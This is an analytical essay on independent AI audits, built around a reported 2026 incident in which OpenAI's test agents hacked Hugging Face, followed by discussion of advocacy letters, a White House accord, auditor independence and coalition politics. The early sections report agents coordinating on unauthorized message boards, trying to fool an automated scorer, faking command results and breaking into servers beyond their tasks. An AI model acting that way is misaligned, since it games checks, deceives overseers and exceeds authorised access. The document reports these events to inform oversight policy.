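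OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents in a similar test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken over an internal software server. OpenAI shut the server down, repaired it and resumed its hacking tests two days later. It says the incident did not affect its customers' data, and it acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

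### What the outside investigators saw

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check what the models had done inside its network and Hugging Face's. To study the models' behavior, it turned to two AI-safety nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, which had a different name when it tested GPT-4 in 2023. Three people from the nonprofits worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their 91-page report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

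Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) got far more access than most outside testers do. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' unedited written reasoning. They also had the messages the agents had left for one another, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis and raised their rate limit tenfold.

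They could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data. They also could not run the prototype behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The investigators' work at OpenAI was originally planned to take two days. On the first visit they had about 285 records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could learn little from that sample about agents that saw the plan but did not take part. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them 1,196 records, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check how complete the new set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they now had the vast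 majority of the relevant activity. The extra visits led them to revise the report significantly, but the decision to offer those visits was OpenAI's.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack usually began with agents that had accidentally received impossible tasks and looked for a way to cheat. In their written reasoning, agents recognized that the attack went beyond their assignment, but most went ahead. At least one called the attack malicious and did not join.

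OpenAI's July announcement had described models trying to steal the test answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. That explanation is more worrying for auditors, because an agent that can fool a scorer could also fool an auditor's test. About 7% of the records contained command results that agents had faked. The investigators noticed only small trials, but they couldn't rule out subtler fakes.

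They had to leave much of the work to AI agents because many of the records ran to millions of words. They found the agents often unreliable and hard to check.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. This scope left out the unauthorized message boards that agents had been using since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13. The investigators also did not examine how training had produced the behavior, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Their own report is therefore good evidence about one week in July, but Congress can't use it to determine whether the same thing could happen again.

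OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from the report, except for a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, and they called the investigation "an excellent precedent". A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticized OpenAI for "demanding these extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, and thought a law might have to require it.

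Some members of Congress weren't satisfied either. On September 2, Representative Greg Casar (2026) told OpenAI that its answers to his questions were insufficient and that it had not released the logs he had asked for. A week later, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had restricted any information for the METR and Redwood investigation.

### From an inquiry to mandatory audits

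Advocacy groups had started writing to Congress before the investigators finished. *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), from the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, is dated July 31, ten days after OpenAI's announcement. More than forty organizations signed it. Public Citizen is listed first, followed by the Tech Oversight Project and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The other signers include many climate groups, the Black Voters Matter Fund, the National Association of Voice Actors and the Future of Life Institute. Ten individuals also signed, most of them academics, such as the computer scientists Moshe Vardi of Rice and Salil Vadhan of Harvard.

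The signers asked Congress to investigate the incident immediately and to examine whether developing and testing frontier AI requires "stronger statutory safeguards and independent oversight". They also wanted states to keep the power to adopt stronger protections. Their letter contained no explicit call for audits, and the request to "examine whether" safeguards were needed would commit Congress to very little. They argued that voluntary arrangements had failed. AI companies had just formed a security alliance, and the signers objected that such groups can't make anyone join or "ensure independent evaluation".

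The next letter concerned a White House framework for evaluating AI models that hardly anyone had seen. In June, Trump had signed an order that let the government check the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agreed (Newsday, 2026). On August 4, officials went over the framework's details with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. The White House did not plan to publish them, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

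In early September more than two dozen organizations asked the White House to release the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology led the letter. The signers included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Free Press and Public Citizen on the left. They argued that the government has a "fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its reviews, that secrecy could entrench the biggest companies, and that Congress should know what was going on. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act.

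A group that opposes regulation could sign this letter, because it asked the government to publish a document and did not ask Congress to impose anything. The letter still matters for audits, because if the government's reviewers pass a model under a secret standard, outsiders can't judge whether the standard was demanding or whether the model met it.

The letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies sent to Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer on September 16 was the most direct about audits. "Auditing of AI models must be both mandatory and conducted independently," the signers wrote. They wanted independent evaluators to examine both the models and how companies develop them, including before a company starts using a model internally. They also wanted binding government standards and room for states to go further.

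Twenty organizations signed, about half of which had also signed the July letter. The climate groups did not sign this time, while more organizations concerned with extreme risks did, such as FAR.AI and the Secure AI Project. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies also signed. The five individual signatories included the New York legislator Alex Bores, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

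The request to examine models before internal use responds to the Hugging Face incident, since an audit tied to public release would not have covered the prototype. But the letter does not specify how much access an auditor should have or what would happen if a company failed an audit. It also describes the danger as "catastrophic and plausibly existential" and doesn't mention discrimination, so legislators could meet all its requests without requiring audits of hiring tools.

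Neither letter to Congress asks for a legal safe harbor for people who test AI without permission. The September letter does name whistleblower protections and safer chatbots for children as further measures that deserve attention. One of its signers was FAR.AI, whose head, Adam Gleave, had co-written a critique of how companies handle outsiders' reports of jailbreaks. The omission is understandable, because the incident was a much stronger argument for auditors inside companies than for a safe harbor. Even with legal protection, outsiders could not have found the problem by testing a public chatbot.

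### Evaluators inside the companies

By the time the Senate letter went out, the heads of several AI companies had endorsed some form of outside checking. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies give teams of outside evaluators "employee-like access" to verify whether the companies were keeping their safety commitments. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes this and other proposals from around the same time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar public commitment on September 12, and his company backed the FRONTIER Act, the House bill with detailed rules for auditors.

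An evaluator with an employee's access might well have caught the July problem early. She could have seen the June 27 alert and asked why nobody had stopped the test. But employees' access varies widely. At OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand in early July what the agents' message board meant, although another team had seen agents using one in May. An evaluator embedded with the wrong team would have been just as unaware. A useful pledge would therefore specify which records she could open and whose meetings she could attend.

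Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested one in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that regulates US stockbrokers. A voluntary AI body would have less power over its members, because companies could leave it. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to the authority by law, and it can fine them or expel them from the business.

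Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, proposed that rivals test one another's models, including those of several Chinese companies. A rival would have the skill and a strong motive to find faults. But it would also have a motive to exaggerate them, and companies would be reluctant to show it anything secret.

Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted agreed measurement methods, a duty to fix what evaluators find, and a clear division of responsibilities, so that evaluations wouldn't become "a checkbox exercise".

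### The dismissed researchers' letter

In October, OpenAI's commitment came into question when the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on it too. The following week they wrote to the company's safety committees and an advisory council.

In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and not to use their own dismissal "as a pretext for stepping away from those partnerships". They feared the company might end its work with METR or give auditors much narrower access. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organizations, and for a commitment to preserve models' readable written reasoning, which the METR and Redwood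 investigators had relied on.

Much of the letter answers accusations. The three deny leaking a story about new model designs to *The Information*, and say they don't believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond their jobs. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she had asked the company to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

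The letter gives the researchers' side of the dispute. Any AI company needs to control what its staff tell outsiders, since a model's design is valuable to competitors and details of a recent breach could help another attacker. If OpenAI had good evidence that the three researchers had shared confidential material without permission or deliberately read an executive's email, it could reasonably have dismissed them whatever they thought about audits. The letter can't show whether OpenAI had such evidence. But the researchers say that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the investigation. If so, it would have been hard for anyone to know exactly what was allowed.

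Whoever was right, the case matters to auditors because documents are of limited use without people to explain them. Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's researchers to tell them how the company had assembled its data, and one of those researchers helped sort through millions of files. An employee who doesn't know what she may say to an auditor will probably say less, and the auditor may never learn what she held back. A company could reduce this risk by stating in writing that its staff may answer an accredited auditor's questions.

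### The White House accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the commitment's four points are internal controls on what models can do, enough authority for the staff who oversee them, outside evaluation, and a board committee to review progress.

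Neither side announced any means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", but also said that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". He still opposed federal legislation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

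Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation but noted that other questions remained unanswered. The case for starting this way is that six companies agreed to outside evaluation within weeks, while Congress was deadlocked. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

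The courts may take up liability first. Plaintiffs in a class action accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer-fraud statute in the Hugging Face break-in, and argue that it is no defense that the models acted on their own. hiQ made a concession under the same statute after scraping LinkedIn, so a law that outside researchers worry about could now be used against an AI company.

The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. It began work in October by telling the companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On December 3 it met the six companies and agreed on the accord's first dates. The table follows the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to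 ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The last column lists points that the reported wording leaves unclear.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a test or a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's qualifications, access and standard; when the work must end |
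| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the full controls must work |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Who decides what counts as a minimum |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if the committee doesn't meet, or finds a breach |

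All five remain voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the accord "nonbinding". A company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor might face a claim for deceiving the public, but the promise is so vague that it would be hard to break.

The controls are meant to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That closely describes the Hugging Face incident, but it doesn't cover a résumé screener that rejects women, and little in the reported commitments would oblige an auditor to check for that kind of discrimination.

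A company could meet the accord's deadline by signing a contract on December 31 with a small testing firm that will spend three weeks sending questions to its public chatbot and then write a report. That auditor would never see an unreleased prototype or an internal security alert, so it would have missed everything important that happened at OpenAI before the break-in. The statement does say that the auditor is to "monitor model safety", which suggests continuing work inside the company, and a company that wanted to honor the accord's purpose could give its auditor that kind of access from the start.

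None of these commitments protects uninvited researchers. The companies choose their evaluators and auditors and promise access only to them. A company that has met every December deadline can still suspend the account of an outside researcher who finds a way past its chatbot's safeguards.

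## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and what gets published

Each of the six companies that promised the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31 will choose its own. Unless it arranges otherwise, the company will also pay the auditor, decide what the auditor can see, and read the report before outsiders do. Accountants also work for the companies they audit, but unlike most AI auditors, they answer to a regulator that can punish a careless audit.

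### How an auditor comes to depend on a company

A company can influence an audit before testing starts by sounding out several firms and asking how each would approach the work. Suppose one competent auditor in five would honestly consider a doubtful safeguard good enough. A company that talks to five auditors has a 67% chance of finding at least one who would (1 − 0.8^5), and it can then hire that auditor without anyone lying or taking a bribe. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor.

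Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many AI assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Some of their staff may also own shares in an AI company where they used to work, because such shares usually can't be sold for some time.

During an audit, the auditor needs documents, computing power and engineers' time from the company. The company can make the audit much harder just by answering slowly. METR and Redwood Research could fill the gaps in their records of the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI chose to invite them back.

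The company then reads the draft and may correct mistakes, but it may also ask for a gentler tone. The METR and Redwood investigators acknowledged changing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after OpenAI commented, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). Those changes may all have been improvements, but readers can't tell because they never saw the earlier draft.

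Repeat business may be the strongest influence on an auditor. Suppose a company normally renews its auditor's yearly contract 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time after a harsh report. An auditor who is renewed keeps the work for another ten years on average (1 ÷ 0.1). A mild report therefore leads to nine more years of work on average (0.9 × 10), and a harsh one to five (0.5 × 10). Writing the harsh report loses the auditor an average of four years' income, even if the company never threatens her.

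The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that the firm ignored signs of fraud. The comparison with AI auditing applies most directly to big consultancies, which may hope to sell an AI company much more than an audit.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing who chooses and pays the auditor helps comes from factory audits in Gujarat, India. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year randomized trial of another system, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

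About half of the 473 plants in the trial, chosen at random, used the new system, which randomly assigned each plant an auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution and leave a modest profit. Engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures were accurate.

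Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (mostly soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants responded by polluting less. The average reduction was modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much pollution varied between plants), but the dirtiest plants cut the most.

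Some auditors in Gujarat worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, in which the plants did not choose or pay them. This matters for AI, where much of the argument concerns who the auditors are.

The size of the effect is harder to generalize to AI audits. Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the trial what random assignment would achieve without the fixed fee or the repeat measurements. Gujarat also had legal limits for each pollutant and a regulator that could shut a plant down. If an auditor truthfully reports that a model sometimes deceives its users, there may be no legal limit on such deception.

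The engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor by measuring the same chimney again. A second team could check some AI audits this way, for example by recalculating the impact ratio in a New York hiring audit or, if the company had kept a copy of the model, by repeating a sample of jailbreak attempts. A judgment that a company manages its risks well would be much harder to check. Gujarat's auditors often misreported numbers they could have reported correctly, but an AI auditor may be honest and still miss an important danger. Repeating the tests wouldn't help if the second team overlooked the same danger.

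Random assignment also requires a large pool of interchangeable auditors. Few organizations can audit frontier developers, and a virus specialist would be a poor choice to investigate a network break-in. Random assignment suits audits of hiring tools much better, because many employers use these tools and every auditor does the same calculation.

### The dispute over publication

When Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in September 2026, he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that the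 companies continued to seek this control until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

The companies fear that evaluators working in their offices could take trade secrets to a rival. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. That would protect secrets, but engineers might be less willing to admit a problem with a colleague listening. Another was to bar evaluators from working at two labs at the same time. This would interfere less with the findings, although a small organization might not have enough people to cover several labs.

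Reuters also spoke to someone familiar with past dealings with the labs, who said that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge the risk. For example, an evaluator might find that a model learned to hide its reasoning because of a training technique that the company treats as a trade secret. If the company removes the technique from the report, other developers who use something similar won't know that they should worry.

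Both companies disputed parts of the account. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. Anthropic said evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. With new firms, it keeps the right to review and approve reports while the firms learn how its models work.

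Anthropic's exception for newcomers has a practical purpose, since someone unfamiliar with a system can easily misread it. But the company could correct errors without the power to block a report. Newcomers also have the most to lose by annoying a client, and the December deadline may bring in many of them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) appeared two days after the Reuters story. The company had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

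METR does well on the financial part of this test, because it says it takes no funding from frontier labs. Operational independence is harder for METR, since an organization that studies unreleased models needs a company to give it access. Anthropic, by contrast, is paying Accenture, and acknowledged when it announced the deal that evaluation should not work this way, according to an article that Stan links to. But Accenture is so big that losing the contract would do it little harm.

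A week after Anthropic's update, the law professor Aswad (2026) raised "inconvenient questions" in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* about whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight. That depends in large part on how Anthropic and METR resolve disagreements. If METR wanted to publish something that Anthropic considered a trade secret, someone would have to decide whether to publish it. Anthropic can also end the arrangement as long as it remains voluntary.

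### Complaints about evaluators' ties

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing AI evaluators too close to the top AI companies. Others object to the evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has devoted much of its effort to preventing an AI catastrophe.

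One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That is a good answer about the August report, but readers of any later METR report on OpenAI should know about the connection. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

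AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. A rule that excluded everyone with a former colleague at OpenAI or Anthropic would indeed exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Someone from Redwood Research offered a different defense in a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, writing that losing the organization's official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

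The harshest criticism came from *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online. It compares evaluators to the experts who advised social media companies on disinformation, and objects that "the people defining the danger are proposed as its official referees". It also complains that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR analyzed an agent's behavior correctly. Its claim that investors in AI companies also support institutions that assess those companies deserves more attention.

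These complaints imply opposite errors. An evaluator who wants to stay on good terms with a company might understate a danger, while one who has spent years warning about catastrophe might overstate it. Hiring someone with no connection to the safety movement could fix the overstatement but make the understatement worse. It would help more to publish enough evidence for skeptics to check the findings, and to give some of the work to people who expect to find no danger.

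Government evaluators wouldn't depend on a company's fees, but they can face political pressure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is supposed to be an independent division of the department. An evaluator there might find it awkward to criticize a company the president had just praised, or to clear one he disliked.

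### Whether audits legitimize harmful systems

Some rights groups would have doubts about even a perfectly independent auditor. In 2023 the AI Now Institute argued in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* that audits should not be the main response to harmful AI. An auditor who checks whether police face recognition works equally well on everyone has already accepted that the police will use it, and a good result makes the system harder to oppose. The institute also feared that audits would distract legislators from firmer rules, such as its proposal with two other groups that August to put the burden of proof on companies.

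The Center for Democracy & Technology is less hostile to outside assessment, but it warned in September 2026 that a badly designed assessment system could miss "the most consequential mechanisms of risk" and neglect the harms that affect people most.

People who fear human extinction have made a similar argument. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* contends that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies and that, as far as its author knows, no evaluation has ever forced a company to do anything. That is no longer quite true, since Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026 after researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards. But the government was reacting to a single report, and no law specified what should follow from such a finding. One commenter on the essay replied that the law need only require companies to work with evaluators,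 instead of relying on their goodwill. Such a law would also have to specify what happens when a model fails an evaluation.

The best answer to these critics is that firm rules need audits too. A ban on models that can help make a biological weapon accomplishes little until someone tests which models can. Gujarat already had pollution limits, but the plants in the trial cut their emissions after the audits became more honest. *Gender Shades* gave companies a reason to improve their face analysis, as AI Now might have predicted, but opponents of police face recognition could also cite its numbers.

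This answer works only if the law attaches consequences to the result, which New York's hiring law largely failed to do. It also doesn't help with a product that people would object to even if it worked perfectly. If legislators think employers shouldn't use software that guesses workers' emotions, they should ban it, because an audit would only measure how well the software guesses.

### Making auditors less dependent

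Koivula and Tlaie propose a shared fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. A nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society and rotate assessors after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel. Even $10 million would pay for several of the second-level audits that Brundage and colleagues price at $1 million or more.

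The plan is weakest at the start, because Koivula and Tlaie want the founding members brought together and first funded by the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies that the assessors would examine. Companies that dislike the fund's choices could also all stop paying unless the law required them to contribute.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that Congress created after Enron's collapse to oversee the accountants of public companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms, and disclosure of financial ties.

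| Remedy | What it would improve | What could still go wrong | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Companies couldn't shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors couldn't win repeat business by pleasing them | A company could obstruct the work or edit the report | Too few qualified auditors for frontier models |
| Pooled fees | No single company could cut off an auditor's income | Companies could cut the fund together | Making every company contribute |
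| Oversight board | A careless or lenient auditor could lose her accreditation | The board could go easy on the profession or yield to political pressure | It needs government backing and agreed standards |
| Right to publish | A company couldn't bury a finding | A company could hire someone else next time | Deciding what counts as a trade secret |

A right to publish would be the quickest to adopt, because a company can write it into the contract. The company could have two weeks, for example, to point out errors and confidential information. The auditor would decide on the wording and mark every cut, and a person both sides had agreed on in advance would settle disputes. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full version, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

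Even an auditor who is free to publish might soften her report to keep the client. A company could remove much of that temptation by signing a non-renewable three-year contract that it can't cancel over unwelcome findings. The auditor would then earn the same fee from that company whether her report was mild or harsh.

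## Why groups that rank risks differently ask for the same access

Groups that fight discrimination and groups that fear human extinction have both campaigned for independent audits, although they disagree about which harms an auditor should look for. Four explanations are plausible, and each predicts something different about who will join a campaign.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
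| Shared obstacle: a company controls access to its system and can shut out any kind of tester | People without access will support the demand, and people who already have it will care less |
| Procedure: a request for outside testing doesn't say which risk is worst | Letters that name no particular harm will attract mixed coalitions, and letters that name one will not |
| Shared people: the same researchers and organizations work in several camps | The same names will appear on different camps' letters |
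| Vague wording: anyone can support an "audit" while nobody has defined it | Support will fall as proposals become more detailed |

### The shared obstacle

The organizers of the March 2024 letter said they were responding to a shared obstacle. Longpre and colleagues wrote that companies' terms hindered research on misuse, bias and copyright, so bias researchers and jailbreak researchers wanted the same clauses changed. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which is closer to the security camp, gave a similar reason. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wrote that journalists, researchers and civil society risk a suspension or a lawsuit when they look for flaws.

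People who already had access seemed to care less. Few frontier-safety organizations were visible among the signers, and Longpre told a frontier-safety audience that it was "less elite folks" who feared losing their accounts.

The explanation fits the letters of 2026 less well, because most of their signers don't test AI models and so have no accounts to lose. Common Cause, for example, campaigns on elections and government ethics. The signers of the September letter to the Senate complained instead that "neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight" into what the models can do. Companies control this obstacle too, but it affects voters as much as researchers.

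Access to a model also wouldn't give civil-rights groups everything they need. Under New York's hiring law, the main obstacle was that employers could decide for themselves whether they had anything to audit.

### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) that people with incompatible values often reach "incompletely theorized agreements". They agree on what to do and on a modest reason for it, and leave their deeper reasons out of the discussion. Three people might support the same law protecting an endangered species, one out of a duty to nature, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might provide a medicine.

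Sunstein distinguished this from agreeing on a principle but not on how to apply it, as when people who all believe murder is wrong disagree about abortion. He also described a middle case, in which people may agree that the government must not discriminate by race but disagree about why and about whether affirmative action is allowed. He observed that legislators have often created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to decide what that means.

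The safe harbor resembles the law on endangered species. It limits what a company may do to a researcher who follows the rules, whether she is testing for sex bias or for weapons advice. Supporters can also all give the modest reason that outsiders find flaws the company missed. A demand for mandatory audits is more like telling an agency to be reasonable, because the camps agree that someone independent should check AI systems but disagree on what to check for.

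In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommended Sunstein's approach to people who disagreed about whether near-term or long-term AI risks deserved more attention. They thought both groups would want to know, among other things, whether publicly naming a faulty product gets the company to fix it. Raji and Buolamwini had already tried to answer that question for face analysis.

Stix and Maas also warned that people who skip the underlying dispute may not know where their agreement ends, so it can break down suddenly over a new question. The case for open testing breaks down in much this way when the test might produce instructions for a weapon. They saw another danger in groups agreeing only on something vague, like "responsible AI development", because the groups would then have stopped arguing about principles without getting a policy in return. Stix and Maas preferred agreements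 on something specific, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

Sunstein's idea fits campaigners less well than the judges he mainly had in mind. Judges have to decide each case together, while a campaigner who dislikes a letter can decline to sign it or write another. The idea also explains how groups can make a joint demand, but not why these groups chose access to AI systems. The obstacle they share better explains that choice.

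### Comparing the letters of 2026

If procedure is what unites the camps, a letter about one camp's harms should attract few signers from the other. Thirty organizations signed such a letter, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), on July 16. The letter calls for mandatory bias testing, including independent third-party audits, in housing, employment, credit, education, insurance, healthcare and public benefits, and doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control.

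The signers wanted audits partly because of a dispute over discrimination law. The disparate impact rule lets people sue over a practice that hurts a protected group even if nobody intended it to. The signers said the Trump administration was trying to eliminate this rule. Without it, victims would have to prove intent, and a company would be safer not knowing how its system treats people. A compulsory bias audit would take away that advantage.

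Two letters to Congress followed, one on July 31 about the Hugging Face break-in and one on September 16 to Senate leaders. Ten of the twenty organizations that signed the September letter had also signed the July letter, or nine if Demand Progress's two sister organizations count separately. The table sorts the twenty by main focus, though several fit in more than one row.

| Main focus | Signed both letters | Signed only the Senate letter |
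|---|---|---|
| Risks from advanced AI | Alliance for Secure AI, Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI, Secure AI Project |
| AI policy, with a broad or unclear focus | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI | Humans in Control |
| Consumers, democracy, economic policy or corporate power | Common Cause, Demand Progress, Economic Security Project Action, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Tech Oversight Project | Common Defense, Consumer Reports, Issue One |
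| Children, young people and families | None | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, Institute for Family Studies |
| Civil rights or fairness research | None | None |

Only three organizations signed both the civil-rights letter and the Senate letter: Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action. Most of these are general advocacy groups that distrust large companies, rather than fairness researchers or frontier-safety specialists. None of the five specialists in advanced AI on the Senate letter had signed the civil-rights letter, and none of the civil-rights organizations or unions on the July 16 letter signed the Senate letter.

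The signers' reasons differ as much as their specialties do. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, wanted mandatory government reviews because he thought voluntary ones could not deal with the cybersecurity problems that models like Claude Mythos raise, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Public Citizen objects to how the companies behave. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, it accused them of warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks while fighting safeguards. Someone can agree with that criticism without having a view on whether discrimination or cyberattacks matter more.

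ARI shares priorities with both camps. In May, ARI (2026) told President Trump that it had long supported both testing models for dangerous capabilities and helping existing agencies oversee AI in the fields they regulate.

The procedural explanation best fits a fourth letter, from September 9, in which the signers asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing AI models. In ARI's press release, Rocco counts 28 organizations and mentions cybersecurity, jobs, children's wellbeing and national security. The signers thanked the administration for its efforts and said they supported "strengthening U.S. innovation" (ARI, 2026), language that probably helped attract groups on the right. The AI Now Institute, which is mainly concerned with present harms, also posted an article about the framework's secrecy, *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

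A letter that names a particular danger can still attract many signers. More than forty organizations signed the July 31 letter, including climate groups with no obvious stake in how OpenAI tests its models. Naming a danger seems to affect which organizations sign more than how many do.

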